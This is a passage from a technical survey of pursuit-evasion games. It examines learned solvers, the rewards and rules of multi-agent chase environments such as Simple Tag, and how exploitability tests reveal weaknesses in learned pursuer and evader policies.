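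This solver uses only extreme settings, so it can only approximate driving straight, which the chauffeur's best play includes, by switching rapidly between hard left and hard right. Very short time steps again lowered the success rate, which in the traffic problem was 82 per cent with steps of 0.025 seconds and over 99.9 per cent with steps of 0.125 seconds.

They tested the solver on a ten-dimensional game in which two cars chase a third on a 10-by-10 field with a round obstacle in the middle. The pursuers drive at speed 1 and have a capture radius of 0.75. The evader can reach speed 2 and turn slightly faster. The evader also loses by hitting a wall or the obstacle, and the pursuers fail if they crash. The opponents in the comparison used MPPI, a planner that simulates many random control sequences and favours the best ones. The pursuers' success rates were:

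| | MPPI evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| MPPI pursuers | 36% | 0% |
| Learned pursuers | 88% | 42% |

The learned policies clearly beat this planner, but the MPPI pursuers were weak opponents because each planned alone and only tried to get closer to the evader. The 42 per cent is hard to interpret without an exact solution, because nobody knows how many of the starting positions would allow perfect pursuers to succeed. Feng and colleagues checked the solver against an exact solution in 40 and 80 dimensions and found mean squared errors of 0.006 and 0.023, but those problems have no adversary.

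### Small equation errors and misplaced barriers

A network that nearly satisfies the equation can still put the barrier in the wrong place. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for smooth value functions that never exceed g. If ∂V/∂τ − H is at most δ everywhere, the learned value exceeds the true one by at most δ times the time left.

For the runners on a line, the true value falls by 0.2 metres for each extra tenth of a second before the deadline. Suppose a network learns a rate of 0.18, an equation error of only 0.02. Ten seconds before the deadline, its value is off by 2 metres. The network therefore puts the barrier at a gap of 19 metres instead of 21, and wrongly classifies an evader who starts 20 metres ahead as safe.

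The bound also requires the error to be small everywhere, while training only reduces the average error over random points. The false zigzag solution on the circular track, for example, violates the equation only at its corners, which random points almost never hit. A smooth network can imitate the zigzag by rounding the corners, leaving large errors only in very narrow regions. Givens and colleagues tested 200,000 random points per network, but this bounds the error on only 99 per cent of the space, and the barrier could lie in the remaining 1 per cent.

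Their own method, ConDR, makes the errors lean to one side. It trains the network to keep ∂V/∂τ − H slightly below zero, so that small mistakes enlarge the unsafe set instead of shrinking it. Another term in the training stops the network from calling every state unsafe. They compared it with DeepReach and MADR on the game of two identical cars, using a grid solution as the reference. In the collision test, the evader started from a safe state and drove straight until the learned value told it to take evasive action, while a learned pursuer attacked:

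| Method | Overlap with the true unsafe set | Unsafe states called safe | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.939 | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| MADR | 0.952 | 2.7% | 17.2% |
| ConDR | 0.929 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

MADR had the best overlap of the three but also the most collisions. Overlap counts reacting too early and reacting too late as equal mistakes, but an evader that reacts too early loses little, while one that reacts too late may be unable to escape. MADR might do better with more training, since Givens and colleagues used 15,000 rounds and Teoh and colleagues used 150,000 for their own two-car game.

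ConDR's guarantee applies to the exact solution of its modified equation, not to the trained network. In the six-coordinate version of the game, its evader still collided in 7.8 per cent of tests, compared with 9.8 per cent for DeepReach. The guarantee also helps only the evader. A state that ConDR classifies as unsafe may be safe, so a pursuer who wants to be sure of capture needs a solver that errs in the opposite direction.

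## How multi-agent learning environments set up pursuit

DeepReach and MADR are methods for finding the value of a game that someone has already written down. Researchers in multi-agent learning usually start from a ready-made environment, a simulator with fixed rules for movement, contact, reward and the length of play. Before any learning begins, these rules may already determine who can win. They may also reward the players for something other than capture or escape.

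### Which chases descend from Isaacs

Artificial intelligence researchers took pursuit problems from several sources, only some of which trace back to Isaacs. The terms "predator" and "prey" come from ecology, where the best-known differential equations describe the sizes of two populations rather than the paths of two animals.

*On Optimal Cooperation of Knowledge Sources* (Benda, Jagannathan and Dodhiawala, 1986), a Boeing technical report, introduced the grid version of pursuit. A knowledge source is one of several specialised programs that work on a shared problem, and the chase gave researchers a simple task for comparing ways to cooperate. In its usual form, four predators and one prey move one square at a time, and the predators win by surrounding the prey so that it cannot move. The prey moves at random and sometimes stays put, which makes it slower on average. Because it does not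 respond to its pursuers, the predators face an optimisation problem for one team rather than a game in Isaacs' sense.

The way an environment sets up pursuit has affected the conclusions people drew from it. In 1992 Richard Korf had each predator move toward the prey and away from the other predators. The method worked so well that he thought pursuit rarely needed explicit cooperation. Thomas Haynes and Sandip Sen later evolved prey against such predators on a grid whose opposite edges join, and one prey always escaped by running in a straight line. Predators that are no faster than the prey cannot catch it from behind, so one of them has to get in front. On this grid, a predator could stop in the prey's path and wait for it to come round, but the evolved predators never found this strategy.

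Tan's 1993 paper *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* put learning hunters on a 10-by-10 grid with randomly moving prey. The hunters could see only a few squares in each direction. They were rewarded for a capture and lightly penalised for every move without one, so they learned to shorten the chase. Tan tested whether hunters who shared what they saw, their past experience or their learned policies would outperform independent ones. When a capture needed two hunters, those who could see each other were slower at first, because they had more states to learn about, but ended up much faster. Sharing hurt in one case, where the hunters could see so little that the extra reports interfered with training. Tan recognised that prey clever enough to escape might leave the hunters with too few captures to learn from.

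Tan cites Bellman's book on dynamic programming and Christopher Watkins' work on Q-learning, but neither Isaacs nor the Boeing report. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) made the chase now called Simple Tag a standard test. It cites Tan and Littman but not Isaacs, and describes the task as a variant of "the classic predator-prey game". It takes the Markov game, originally Shapley's model, from Littman. This line of work therefore leads back to RAND through Bellman and Shapley rather than Isaacs.

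Isaacs influenced research on simulated evolution. *Co-Evolution of Pursuit and Evasion I* (Miller and Cliff, 1994) cites both his 1951 paper and his book, and explains his tenet of transition to biologists and roboticists. It summarizes the tenet as a rule that the pursuer should always approach the capture state as fast as possible. This is correct if "approach" means reducing the value of the game, but not if it means reducing the distance to the evader, because the pursuer in the homicidal chauffeur game sometimes has to drive away first.

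Miller and Cliff proposed evolving pursuers and evaders against each other in simulation because of the limits of differential game theory. The theory usually assumes two players with fixed roles, constant speeds, perfect information and opposed payoffs. Mathematicians can relax one or two of these assumptions at a time, but not all at once. The theory also assumes that players decide instantly, whereas an animal's nervous system may be no faster than its muscles. Researchers who later evolved robot predators and prey cited Miller and Cliff's review.

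Earlier experiments by John Koza used Isaacs' games directly. Koza evolved strategies for one side at a time, in the squad car game and in the simple chase between two runners on an open field, whose solution was already known. Against a perfect evader, a population of 500 programs produced a nearly optimal pursuer within 51 generations.

*Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* (Reynolds, 1994) uses the children's game, in which the pursuer and the evader swap roles after each touch. Reynolds measured the fitness of simulated vehicles by having them play against others from the same evolving population, and so did not need an expert player to judge them. Miller and Cliff report that some of the evolved vehicles approached the performance of a known optimal controller. They also point out that the conditions were easy, with constant speed, instant turning, perfect information and no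 obstacles.

Machine learning researchers began to work explicitly on differential games soon afterwards. Sheppard noted in *Colearning in Differential Games* (1998) that almost all research on learning to play games had used finite sets of states and actions. The missile and aircraft experiment by Harmon, Baird and Klopf is also part of this work on differential games.

Without a citation, the resemblance between Simple Tag and a differential game is not evidence that one derives from the other, because anyone who puts a chaser and a runner on a plane arrives at much the same structure. An author who does not cite Isaacs may still have heard of him.

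### Simple Tag in numbers

In Simple Tag, three predators try to touch one prey on a flat map with two round obstacles. It belongs to the Multi Particle Environments, a set of simple two-dimensional worlds that came out of OpenAI and that the Farama Foundation, a non-profit organisation, now maintains. The source code of the Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* has these default settings:

| | Each predator | The prey |
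|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Acceleration | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Body radius | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Reward per contact | +10 to every predator | −10 |
| Penalty for leaving the map | None | Up to 10 per step for each coordinate |

All four players start at rest at random points in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. An episode lasts 25 steps of 0.1 time units each, or 2.5 units in total, during which the prey can travel a distance of about 3. A predator makes contact with the prey when their centres are less than 0.125 apart, which is the sum of their radii.

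The prey's top speed is 1.3 times a predator's (μ = 1.3), so a single predator cannot run it down in open space. The prey also accelerates faster, so it has the advantage from the first step. For point capture, each predator blocks headings up to arcsin(1/1.3), or about 50 degrees, on either side. Three predators block about 302 degrees at most, so it would take four to block every straight escape.

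The contact distance helps the predators. If all players move at top speed, a predator at distance r can intercept a prey whose heading is within an angle θ of the direction to that predator, where

cos θ = [√((μ² − 1)(r² − l²)) − l] / (μr)

and l is the contact distance. Three evenly spaced predators block every straight escape when θ is at least 60 degrees, which here means that r is at most about 0.74. That is more than a third of the width of the map, so three well-placed predators have a real chance. It is still not a guarantee of capture, because the prey can turn.

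The map has no walls. Instead, the prey loses points at every step according to how far each of its coordinates is from zero. The penalty is zero up to 0.9, rises to 1 at the edge of the map, and then grows exponentially to 2.7 at 1.5 and 7.4 at 2, with a maximum of 10. A prey that keeps running straight out from the centre loses about 100 points in an episode, as much as from ten contacts. One that stays exactly on the edge for all 25 steps loses 25. A prey in trouble can therefore gain by briefly leaving the map.

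### What the players are paid for

The default game continues after contact. The prey loses 10 points at each step for each predator touching it, so the payoff measures how much contact takes place rather than how soon it begins.

In Isaacs' terms, Simple Tag is a game of degree with a payoff that accumulates until a fixed deadline. It has no game of kind unless the experimenter defines winning. A prey that is touched by a single predator only at step 2 loses 10 points, while one that avoids all contact until step 21 and is then held by one predator for the last five steps loses 50. A time-to-capture game would rank the second prey higher because it was caught later.

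The game is not strictly zero-sum either. According to the Farama Foundation's *MPE*, the general guide to these environments, rewards in the adversarial ones are "not always in a perfectly zero-sum manner". Here, every predator receives 10 points whenever any predator touches the prey, so a single contact gives the team 30 points in total while the prey loses 10. Treating the team as one player and counting the shared reward once removes this mismatch, but not the one created by the boundary penalty. The predators gain nothing by driving the prey off the map, although the prey may lose more there than from a touch. Adding the amount of this penalty to the predators' shared reward would make the game zero-sum between the team and the prey.

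The game also differs from the theory in what the players observe. They need six or seven steps to reach top speed, so their velocities are part of the state, but the prey does not observe the predators' velocities. Without a memory of earlier positions, it cannot tell a predator rushing toward it from one standing still. No player observes how many steps remain, although good play near a deadline depends on the time left.

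The simulator also checks for contact only once per step. A predator and a prey running toward each other at top speed get 0.23 units closer each step, and the zone in which they touch is 0.25 units across at its widest. If their paths are more than about 0.05 units apart, they can pass through each other's contact zone between two checks, and the simulator misses the contact. The same ambiguity arises in a graph game when two players pass each other on an edge.

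The current version of the Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* has an option that ends the episode once predators are touching every prey at once. With one prey, the first contact ends the game, which makes it much closer to a game of kind. Another option starts training with a slow prey and speeds it up in three stages, to 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its full speed. The prey moves at 0.65, 0.975 and 1.3 times the predators' speed in these stages, so a lone predator could eventually catch it in the first two but not in the third.

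The 25-step deadline limits how large a gap a predator can close. When predator and prey both start from rest and the prey runs directly away, the predator can close a gap of about 0.8 at the first stage but only about 0.05 at the second. In theory the predator wins this middle stage, but from most starting positions it runs out of time before it catches the prey.

### Speed matters more than the learning method

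Lowe and colleagues used the chase to test MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents' policies change. In MADDPG, every agent has an actor, which chooses actions from the agent's own observations, and a critic, which estimates the agent's future reward. During training, the critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents. Once all the actions are given, changes in the other agents' policies do not affect the next state. After training, the agents use only their actors.

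Training moves the critic's estimate toward the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state, with all players following their current policies. The minimax Bellman update instead takes a minimum or maximum over the opponent's choices. The critic therefore estimates how well a player will do against its present opponents, which may be far from the value of the game.

For comparison, they trained players with DDPG, in which each agent has its own critic and learns separately. They paired predators and prey from both methods and counted touches per episode, with three predators and three obstacles:

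| Predators' method and prey's speed | Touches of MADDPG prey | Touches of DDPG prey |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, prey 30% faster | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| DDPG, prey 30% faster | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| MADDPG, prey 100% faster | 0.202 | 0.405 |
| DDPG, prey 100% faster | 0.298 | 0.321 |

Making the prey faster cuts the number of touches by a factor of between 29 and 54, while the choice of method changes it by a factor of two at most. We would expect this from the capture conditions. If the bodies have the sizes in the published code, three predators can block every straight escape of a prey twice as fast as they are only from within 0.25 units of the prey, compared with 0.74 units for the slower prey. Random placement also puts at least one predator in contact with the prey at the start of about one episode in 29, so some of the remaining touches may be accidents.

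The comparison between methods is less clear in the faster game. MADDPG predators did better than DDPG predators against DDPG prey, but worse against MADDPG prey. With three training runs and so few touches, the ranking may well be due to chance.

Lowe and colleagues also trained players that pick one of two learned policies at random before each episode, so that an opponent cannot adapt to a single policy. In a chase with four predators and one obstacle, the predators touched the prey an average of 0.201 times per episode when neither side did this. The average fell to 0.125 when only the prey did it, and rose slightly to 0.211 when only the predators did.

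A critic that sees everything is not an advantage in every pursuit task. In *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026) compared centralised and independent Q-learning on a grid small enough to store every value in a table, varying the agents' speed and stamina. Centralised learning gave no consistent advantage, and independent learners often did better, even when all the agents could see everything. A ranking of methods at one speed ratio may therefore not hold at another.

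It can also be hard to tell from scores which side a setting favours. In a larger version of the chase, 60 slower predators hunted 20 faster prey among five obstacles, with the same 10 points per contact and the same kind of boundary penalty. The predators had positive scores under all four learning methods tested, and the researchers concluded that the setting favoured them. They may be right, since the predators outnumbered the prey three to one. But the predators gained points for contact and had no way to lose any, so a positive score shows only that some contact took place.

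### Four other environments

Other popular environments differ from Simple Tag in almost every rule. SISL Pursuit comes from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory and, like earlier pursuit problems, is played on a grid. Adversarial Pursuit is part of MAgent, a platform for very large numbers of simple agents. Predator-Prey belongs to Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's collection of social situations for testing agents. OpenAI's hide-and-seek, from 2019, became known for the tools and shelters its players learned to use.

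| | SISL Pursuit | MAgent Adversarial Pursuit | Melting Pot Predator-Prey | OpenAI hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Grid; evaders move at random | Grid; predators are larger and slower | Grid; players slow down when their stamina runs out | Continuous, with boxes and ramps to move |
| Capture rule | Pursuers surround an evader, which disappears | A predator tags a prey, which stays in play | A predator eats a prey, which returns later | A seeker sees a hider |
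| Boundary | Walls and a central obstacle | Walls and obstacles | Walls, plus tall grass that only prey can enter | Walls, or a penalty for straying too far |
| Sight | 7 by 7 squares | A small window around each agent | A window that extends mostly forward | Line of sight within a forward cone |
| Reward | +5 per capture, +0.01 per touch, −0.1 per step | +1 and −1 per tag; each tag attempt costs 0.2 | Predators gain by eating prey, and prey by eating apples and acorns | Hiders get +1 per step if all are hidden and −1 if not; seekers get the opposite |
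| Horizon | 500 steps, or until no evaders remain | 500 steps | Fixed length | 240 steps; seekers cannot move for the first 40% |

None of these is a time-to-capture game between two sides that both try to win. SISL Pursuit comes closest in its reward, because captured evaders disappear and each step is penalised, but its evaders move at random, so it is an optimisation problem for the pursuers. A high score in it does not show that the pursuers could catch an evader that tried to escape.

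In Adversarial Pursuit, as in Simple Tag, predators gain reward by trapping a prey and tagging it repeatedly. A penalty for each attempt discourages indiscriminate tagging and keeps the predators' and prey's rewards from summing to zero.

In Melting Pot, a predator cannot eat a prey if the prey nearby outnumber the predators nearby. As with the lion and the hyenas, a group has to be large enough to win, but here the group is defending itself. The prey also have to leave safety to eat acorns, so a prey that stays hidden in the grass is never caught but scores nothing. We can use the capture conditions to work out whether a given prey could escape, but not whether it should risk being caught to get an acorn.

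The rewards in hide-and-seek are zero-sum except for a penalty for straying. The teams compete over visibility, much as the players do in the surveillance-evasion game. The hiders can also lock boxes in place and seal themselves into a room. A barrier calculated for the original arena then no longer applies, because the state now includes the position of every movable object.

### When crashing beats being caught

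Rewarding agents for moving safely can create new ways to win. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a drone with a net to catch another drone inside a box-shaped arena. Both drones learned to control their own thrust and rotation. Gavin et al. applied the capture condition before training by giving the drones equal manoeuvrability, reasoning that a single pursuer cannot intercept a faster evader.

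The pursuer gains 10 points for a catch, and the evader loses 10. At every step, the pursuer also loses 0.001 points per metre of distance to the evader, and the evader gains the same amount. These rewards sum to zero across the two drones. A drone that hits the ground or leaves the arena loses 30 points and ends the episode, but its opponent receives nothing. Gavin and colleagues chose this rule so that the drones would learn to chase and evade instead of forcing each other to crash.

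The size of the crash penalty also matters, because if it were below 10 points, an evader about to be caught would do better to fly into the ground. A pursuer might also crash on purpose to stop the distance penalty from accumulating. At a constant distance of 20 metres, however, the distance penalty is 0.02 points per step, or 20 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps, which is less than the 30-point crash penalty even before discounting.

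Withholding the reward does not entirely remove the incentive to make an opponent crash. An evader that would otherwise lose 10 points for being caught loses nothing if the pursuer hits a wall first. Evaders in this arena can quickly learn to fly close to the walls, where the pursuer tends not to follow. Gavin and colleagues added a buffer zone along each wall and penalised only the evader for entering it. The buffer keeps the chase in the middle of the arena, but also changes the game by giving the evader less usable space than the pursuer.

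Over several rounds, the pursuer drone found a way to catch the evader, and the evader then learned to escape that tactic. Eventually their rewards levelled off, which Gavin and colleagues took as a sign that the policies were approaching an equilibrium. This is weak evidence, because level rewards show only that neither drone was still improving against the other, and a different opponent might beat either of them.

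### Designing a chase with a known winner

A designer who wants the theory to say who should win can build the environment around it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the ratios that determine the outcome. These are the speed ratio, the capture radius relative to the turning radius or the size of the arena, and the distance a player covers in one step relative to the capture radius.
2. Find the side that must win from each starting state, from a formula if there is one and otherwise from a numerical solution. The deadline has to be part of this calculation.
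3. Make the reward match the question. For time to capture, end the episode at the first capture, charge the pursuers one point per step as a team and pay the evader the same amount.
4. Choose starting states on both sides of the barrier, including some close to it.

For example, Simple Tag can be simplified by removing the obstacles and boundary penalty and letting all four players run at speed 1 and turn instantly, while keeping the contact distance of 0.125. If the prey starts strictly inside the triangle with the three predators at its corners, the predators can force capture. If the prey starts more than 0.125 outside the triangle, it can escape by running directly away from the triangle's nearest point. For starting positions in the narrow band between these regions, the designer can calculate the outcome separately or exclude them.

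The usual random starting positions would make this a poor test. When four points fall at random in a square, the chance that a given one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three is 11/144, or about 7.6 per cent. Even if every start in the band also led to capture, perfect predators would win less than 19 per cent of games. A success rate of 15 per cent could be close to the best possible, but a reader who did not know the barrier would probably take it for failure. Starting the prey inside the triangle in half of the games and well outside it in the other half gives each side games it should win.

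The standard episode of 25 steps can also end before a capture that the theory guarantees. If the predators start evenly spaced around the prey at a distance of 1 and each keeps its direction from the prey constant, the sum of the three distances falls by at least √3, or about 1.73, per unit of time. Contact must come before the sum has fallen by 2.625, which takes at most 1.52 units of time, or 16 steps. A prey near the edge of the triangle formed by the predators can last longer. Suppose the predators start at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the prey at (0, 0.05), just inside the triangle. If the prey runs straight out across the nearest edge, no predator can touch it for 28 steps. A longer episode would solve this. Shorter time steps would also help, because a player now moves 0.1 units, nearly the whole contact distance, before its opponents can react.

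If the players have limited turning, the choice of ratios determines whether there is a barrier to test. In the homicidal chauffeur game, a capture radius above the critical value lets the car win from every start, so the pedestrian can at best delay capture. Below that value, random starts over a large field would almost all favour the pedestrian, so the designer has to place enough starts inside the car's small winning region to test the car's policy.

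## Testing learned policies against known solutions

A learned policy may beat every opponent its designers try and still lose badly to one they did not think of. Exploitability measures this risk as the gap between the value of the game and the result the policy gets against the opponent that does best against it. In a game with a known solution, researchers can measure all or at least part of this gap.

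### Exploitability

Let J(p, e) be the average payoff when the pursuer uses policy p and the evader uses policy e. The pursuer tries to make it small and the evader tries to make it large. If V is the value of the game, the exploitability of each policy is

pursuer: max over e′ of J(p, e′) − V

evader: V − min over p′ of J(p′, e).

The opponent policy that reaches this maximum or minimum is a best response. Neither exploitability can be negative, and both are zero only if the two policies form an equilibrium.

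In the game of a cop and a robber on a single edge, consider just one round, and let the payoff be the robber's chance of getting away. The robber gets away if both players stay or both cross. At equilibrium each tosses a fair coin, so the value is 0.5. Suppose a learned cop crosses with probability 0.7 and a learned robber crosses with probability 0.6:

| Learned policy | Best response | Robber's chance of getting away | Exploitability |
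|---|---|---|---|
| Cop crosses with probability 0.7 | Robber always crosses | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Robber crosses with probability 0.6 | Cop always stays | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two exploitabilities add up to 0.3, the difference between 0.7 and 0.4. The game's value cancels out, so researchers can calculate the sum without solving the game. Ding calls this sum the duality gap. Other papers, including *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), divide it by the number of players and call the average "exploitability". Published figures can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same pair of policies.

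### Why a high win rate is not enough

A match between two policies gives J(p, e) for only one evader, and another evader may do much better against the same pursuer. A pursuer that wins 95 per cent of its games against one opponent can guarantee a win rate of at most 95 per cent against all opponents, and possibly zero. Feng and colleagues' learned evader, for example, always escaped from the MPPI pursuers but often lost to the learned ones. In self-play, both policies also learn from the same games, so they may neglect the same moves.

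Testing a policy against an opponent that plays the exact equilibrium can miss a flaw. If a cop always crosses, a robber who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to cross escapes half the time. That rate equals the value of the game, so the cop appears optimal. But a robber who always crosses escapes every time, so the cop's exploitability is 0.5, the largest possible.

This can also happen in games without randomness. Suppose the pursuer in the chase between two runners runs at full speed while the evader is moving, but stops whenever the evader stops. The exact evader always runs away, so this pursuer catches it in 10 seconds, as a perfect pursuer would, but the same pursuer never catches an evader that stands still.

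Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much of a player's weakness an equilibrium opponent can fail to exploit. They used Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, two games small enough to calculate best responses exactly. They trained a player with a standard reinforcement learning method for 100,000 games and matched it against a near-equilibrium player. The near-equilibrium player won 30 per cent of what a best response would have won in Leduc poker, and 87 per cent in Liar's Dice. In both games, the trained player was slightly more exploitable than a player that moved at random.

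### Training an exploiter

Finding the best evader against a fixed pursuer is a one-player problem, which backward induction solves exactly on a small graph. In larger games, researchers train a new policy, called an exploiter, against the fixed one. Ding tested policies for two-player Atari games this way. *NashPG* (2025) reports exact exploitability for four small games and uses trained exploiters and direct matches for larger ones.

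An exploiter is only one possible opponent, so its result gives a lower bound on exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) notes that a better exploiter might have found larger weaknesses in the Liar's Poker program it tested.

The bound can be very loose. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against a chess program at several stages of its training. They could exploit the version saved after 50,000 rounds, but none from 100,000 rounds onward. The program was still far from unbeatable, since it could not beat the stronger levels of the chess engine Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never won a game and so had no signal to learn from. In Go, their exploiter reliably beat a program that had won every game against two other Go programs. The exploiter took advantage of an error in how that program judged positions at the end of the game.

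An exact best response, where available, is also much faster to compute than a learned one. In Leduc poker, the exact version took 30 microseconds, while the learned version took 150 seconds.

The result also depends on how the policy chooses its moves during the test. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes an agent for competitive Pokémon that solves a simplified game before each decision. On a scale from −1 to 1, a best response gained an average of 0.0004 when the agent drew its move from the full mixed strategy, but 0.117 when the agent always took the most probable move.

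In a game of kind, exploitability from a single starting state can also be too crude a measure. If the pursuer should win from that state but the evader can escape by one clever path, a deterministic pursuer is as exploitable there as one that never moves. Timbers and colleagues suggest also reporting how much training the exploiter needed. In pursuit games, averaging over many starting states helps too.

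### An exact opponent on street maps

In *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies for chases on graphs and tested them against an exact solution. In their main game, two pursuers chase one evader. All players see every position and act simultaneously, either staying put or moving along an edge. The pursuers win when at least half of them are adjacent to the evader at the same time, so one of the two is enough. Lu and colleagues chose this rule because it ensures that perfect pursuers win every game on all their test graphs.

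The exact solver, called an oracle, uses backward induction to number each state by how many moves the pursuers need to win, wherever the evader goes. A graph with 500 vertices and two pursuers has 125 million states, and numbering them took about 10 seconds on a desktop processor. The exact pursuers choose the move with the smallest worst-case number, and the exact evader tries to keep the number as large as possible.

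Because the players move simultaneously, these policies are not always an equilibrium. The pursuers' number is calculated as if they commit to a move first, and the evader's choice as if the evader does. Lu and colleagues prove that the policies are exact if the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which neither side needs to randomise, but the game on a single edge has none. Anyone with the table of numbers can test for such an equilibrium by checking whether both orders of commitment give the same number in every state. Where the numbers differ, the pursuers can still force capture within the stated number of moves, but the evader's policy may not be the best available.

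Lu and colleagues made 152 training graphs from 76 computer-generated maps, one small and one large for each map. The learning pursuers played on these graphs against the exact evader, and an extra term in the training pushed them toward the exact pursuers' moves. The network received the shortest-path distance from every vertex to every player, which means the same thing on any map.

They tested the policies on ten graphs that were not in the training set, without any further training. These were a 10-by-10 grid, the board of the game Scotland Yard, a downtown district and seven well-known places. The players started more than five edges apart, and a game ended after 128 moves. The table shows how often the pursuers won. The results against the exact evader are averages over 500 games, and the trained exploiter is an evader that learned to beat these particular pursuers on that map:

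| Map | Learned pursuers, exact evader | Learned pursuers, trained exploiter | Shortest-path pursuers, exact evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-by-10 grid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scotland Yard | 99% | 100% | 17% |
| Downtown | 99% | 99% | 17% |
| Times Square | 98% | 95% | 14% |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 62% | 67% | 2% |
| Sagrada Família | 66% | 76% | 4% |
| The Bund, Shanghai | 60% | 56% | 13% |
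| Eiffel Tower | 97% | 98% | 81% |
| Big Ben | 91% | 94% | 13% |
| Sydney Opera House | 74% | 80% | 13% |

The learned pursuers do much more than run toward the evader, since shortest-path pursuers fail on most of the maps. On one generated map, the exact evader led the shortest-path pursuers around the same loop for 20 moves. But learned and shortest-path pursuers both win every game on the grid, so it can't be used to tell the two methods apart.

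The learned pursuers won every game against the learned evader on all ten maps, but they lost 40 per cent of their games on the Bund to the exact evader. Perfect pursuers are known to win all of those games, so the losses are due entirely to the learned policy. Testing against the learned evader alone would not have revealed this weakness.

The learned evader came closer to matching the exact one. Against the exact pursuers, it lasted 3 to 23 per cent fewer moves than the exact evader, depending on the map.

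### Exploiters that did no better than the exact opponent

Lu and colleagues trained each exploiter for 20,000 games and recorded its best result. These exploiters had no overall advantage over the exact evader, doing better on two maps, equally well on two and worse on six. On nine of the ten maps, exploiters trained against the learned evader took longer to catch it than the exact pursuers did. Lu and colleagues suggest that the exploiters were hard to train because the policies are fairly strong, and conclude that the policies are robust.

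The exploiter's failure shows only that its training fell short, and the learned pursuers may still have larger weaknesses. A true best response does at least as well against them as any other opponent, including the exact evader. At the Sagrada Família, the pursuers won 76 per cent of games against the exploiter and 66 per cent against the exact evader, so the exploiter cannot have been close to a best response.

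The strongest known opponent on each map still gives a useful lower bound on the pursuers' exploitability. On the Bund, the exploiter held the pursuers to 56 per cent, so their exploitability is at least 0.44 if the payoff is the chance of escape. (The difference between 56 and 60 per cent may be due to chance.) The true figure could be higher, especially as the pursuers trained against exact evaders on other maps and may be less prepared for unusual opponents.

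It was probably feasible to compute an exact best response. The graph of the Bund has 200 vertices, so two pursuers and an evader have 8 million possible positions. The learned policy depends only on the current positions, so one could calculate its move probabilities in every state, store them in a table and solve the evader's one-player problem by backward induction.

### When the exact pursuer is no longer exact

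Lu and colleagues also tried a graph with a few very well-connected vertices, on which two pursuers cannot guarantee capture. Their exact pursuers caught the exact evader in 10 per cent of games, while the learned pursuers succeeded in 44 per cent. On a map of Singapore, they made the rule stricter by requiring both pursuers to be adjacent to the evader. The exact pursuers' success rate fell from 100 to 4 per cent, and the learned pursuers' from 78 to 49 per cent.

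The learned pursuers could win more often because they randomise. If no fixed plan guarantees capture from a state, the table has no finite number for that state and gives the pursuers little guidance. A pursuer that moves unpredictably may still catch the evader, like the cop who tosses a coin. The oracle's policies are therefore not a benchmark for perfect play in these games, although the oracle can still identify the states from which a fixed plan forces capture.

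With six pursuers, the exact table would be too large. Lu and colleagues divided the pursuers into three pairs, each following the exact two-pursuer policy, and built a matching evader that prepares for the worst possible division. The learned pursuers won 85 to 100 per cent of games against it. This evader is only approximately optimal, so these win rates are upper limits on what the learned pursuers can guarantee.

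### Grasper and PSRO

Much recent work on chases in street networks uses policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, in which each side keeps a growing collection of policies. In every round, the program plays the two collections against each other and calculates how each side should mix its policies. It then trains a best response to each side's mixture and adds it to the other side's collection. PSRO thus makes exploiters part of the training, but like the test, it depends on how good they are. If they are poor, the policies may stop improving before they reach an equilibrium.

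Lu and colleagues trained PSRO policies on their ten test graphs. Their own pursuers, which had not been trained on those graphs, caught the PSRO evader in every game. On the Sydney Opera House graph, the PSRO pursuers took an average of 67 moves against the learned evader and failed in 23 per cent of games. The exact pursuers needed 22 moves against the same evader, so the PSRO pursuers' poor results were due to their own play rather than the evader's skill.

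*Grasper* (Li, Černý and colleagues, 2024) speeds up PSRO with a network that produces a starting policy for each new game, which PSRO then refines. The network receives the map, the exits, the starting positions and the time limit. The game has five pursuers, eight exits and a limit of 6 to 10 moves. The pursuers always know where the evader is, but the evader cannot see them. The pursuers score 1 if they catch the evader or time runs out, and −1 if the evader reaches an exit.

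Li and colleagues report a "worst-case utility", but it is computed only against evaders that choose an exit at the start and take a shortest path to it. They argue that this restriction matters little, because an evader that cannot see its pursuers cannot react to them, and that the shortest path is the worst case for the pursuers. But an evader that could also wait or take a detour would do at least as well, so the reported score is an upper bound on the pursuers' true worst-case utility.

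They also selected the test games by Grasper's score before refinement, which had to be between 0.8 and 0.9 for games from the training set and between 0.1 and 0.2 for new games. They wanted to exclude games that were too easy or too hard, but this makes the selection depend on one of the methods they were comparing. With a known solution, they could have removed the hopeless games without using any competitor's score.

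Lu and colleagues could not reproduce this selection, so they tested their method on 1,000 random games and removed only those that one side clearly could not win. Their pursuers scored 0.637 on the grid and 0.652 on the Scotland Yard map, meaning they stopped the evader in about 82 and 83 per cent of games. In Grasper's published results, only Grasper reached this level after ten minutes of refinement, and only on the Scotland Yard map. This is weak evidence that one method is better, because the two sets of games differ. Lu and colleagues also had no exact solution for the game with exits, and trained against a rule of thumb that assigns pursuers to exits, so we do not know how close 0.65 is to the best possible score.

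*R2PS* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to pursuers that cannot always see the evader. It trains them against an evader that can anticipate their moves.

### Ninety versions of a chase in orbit

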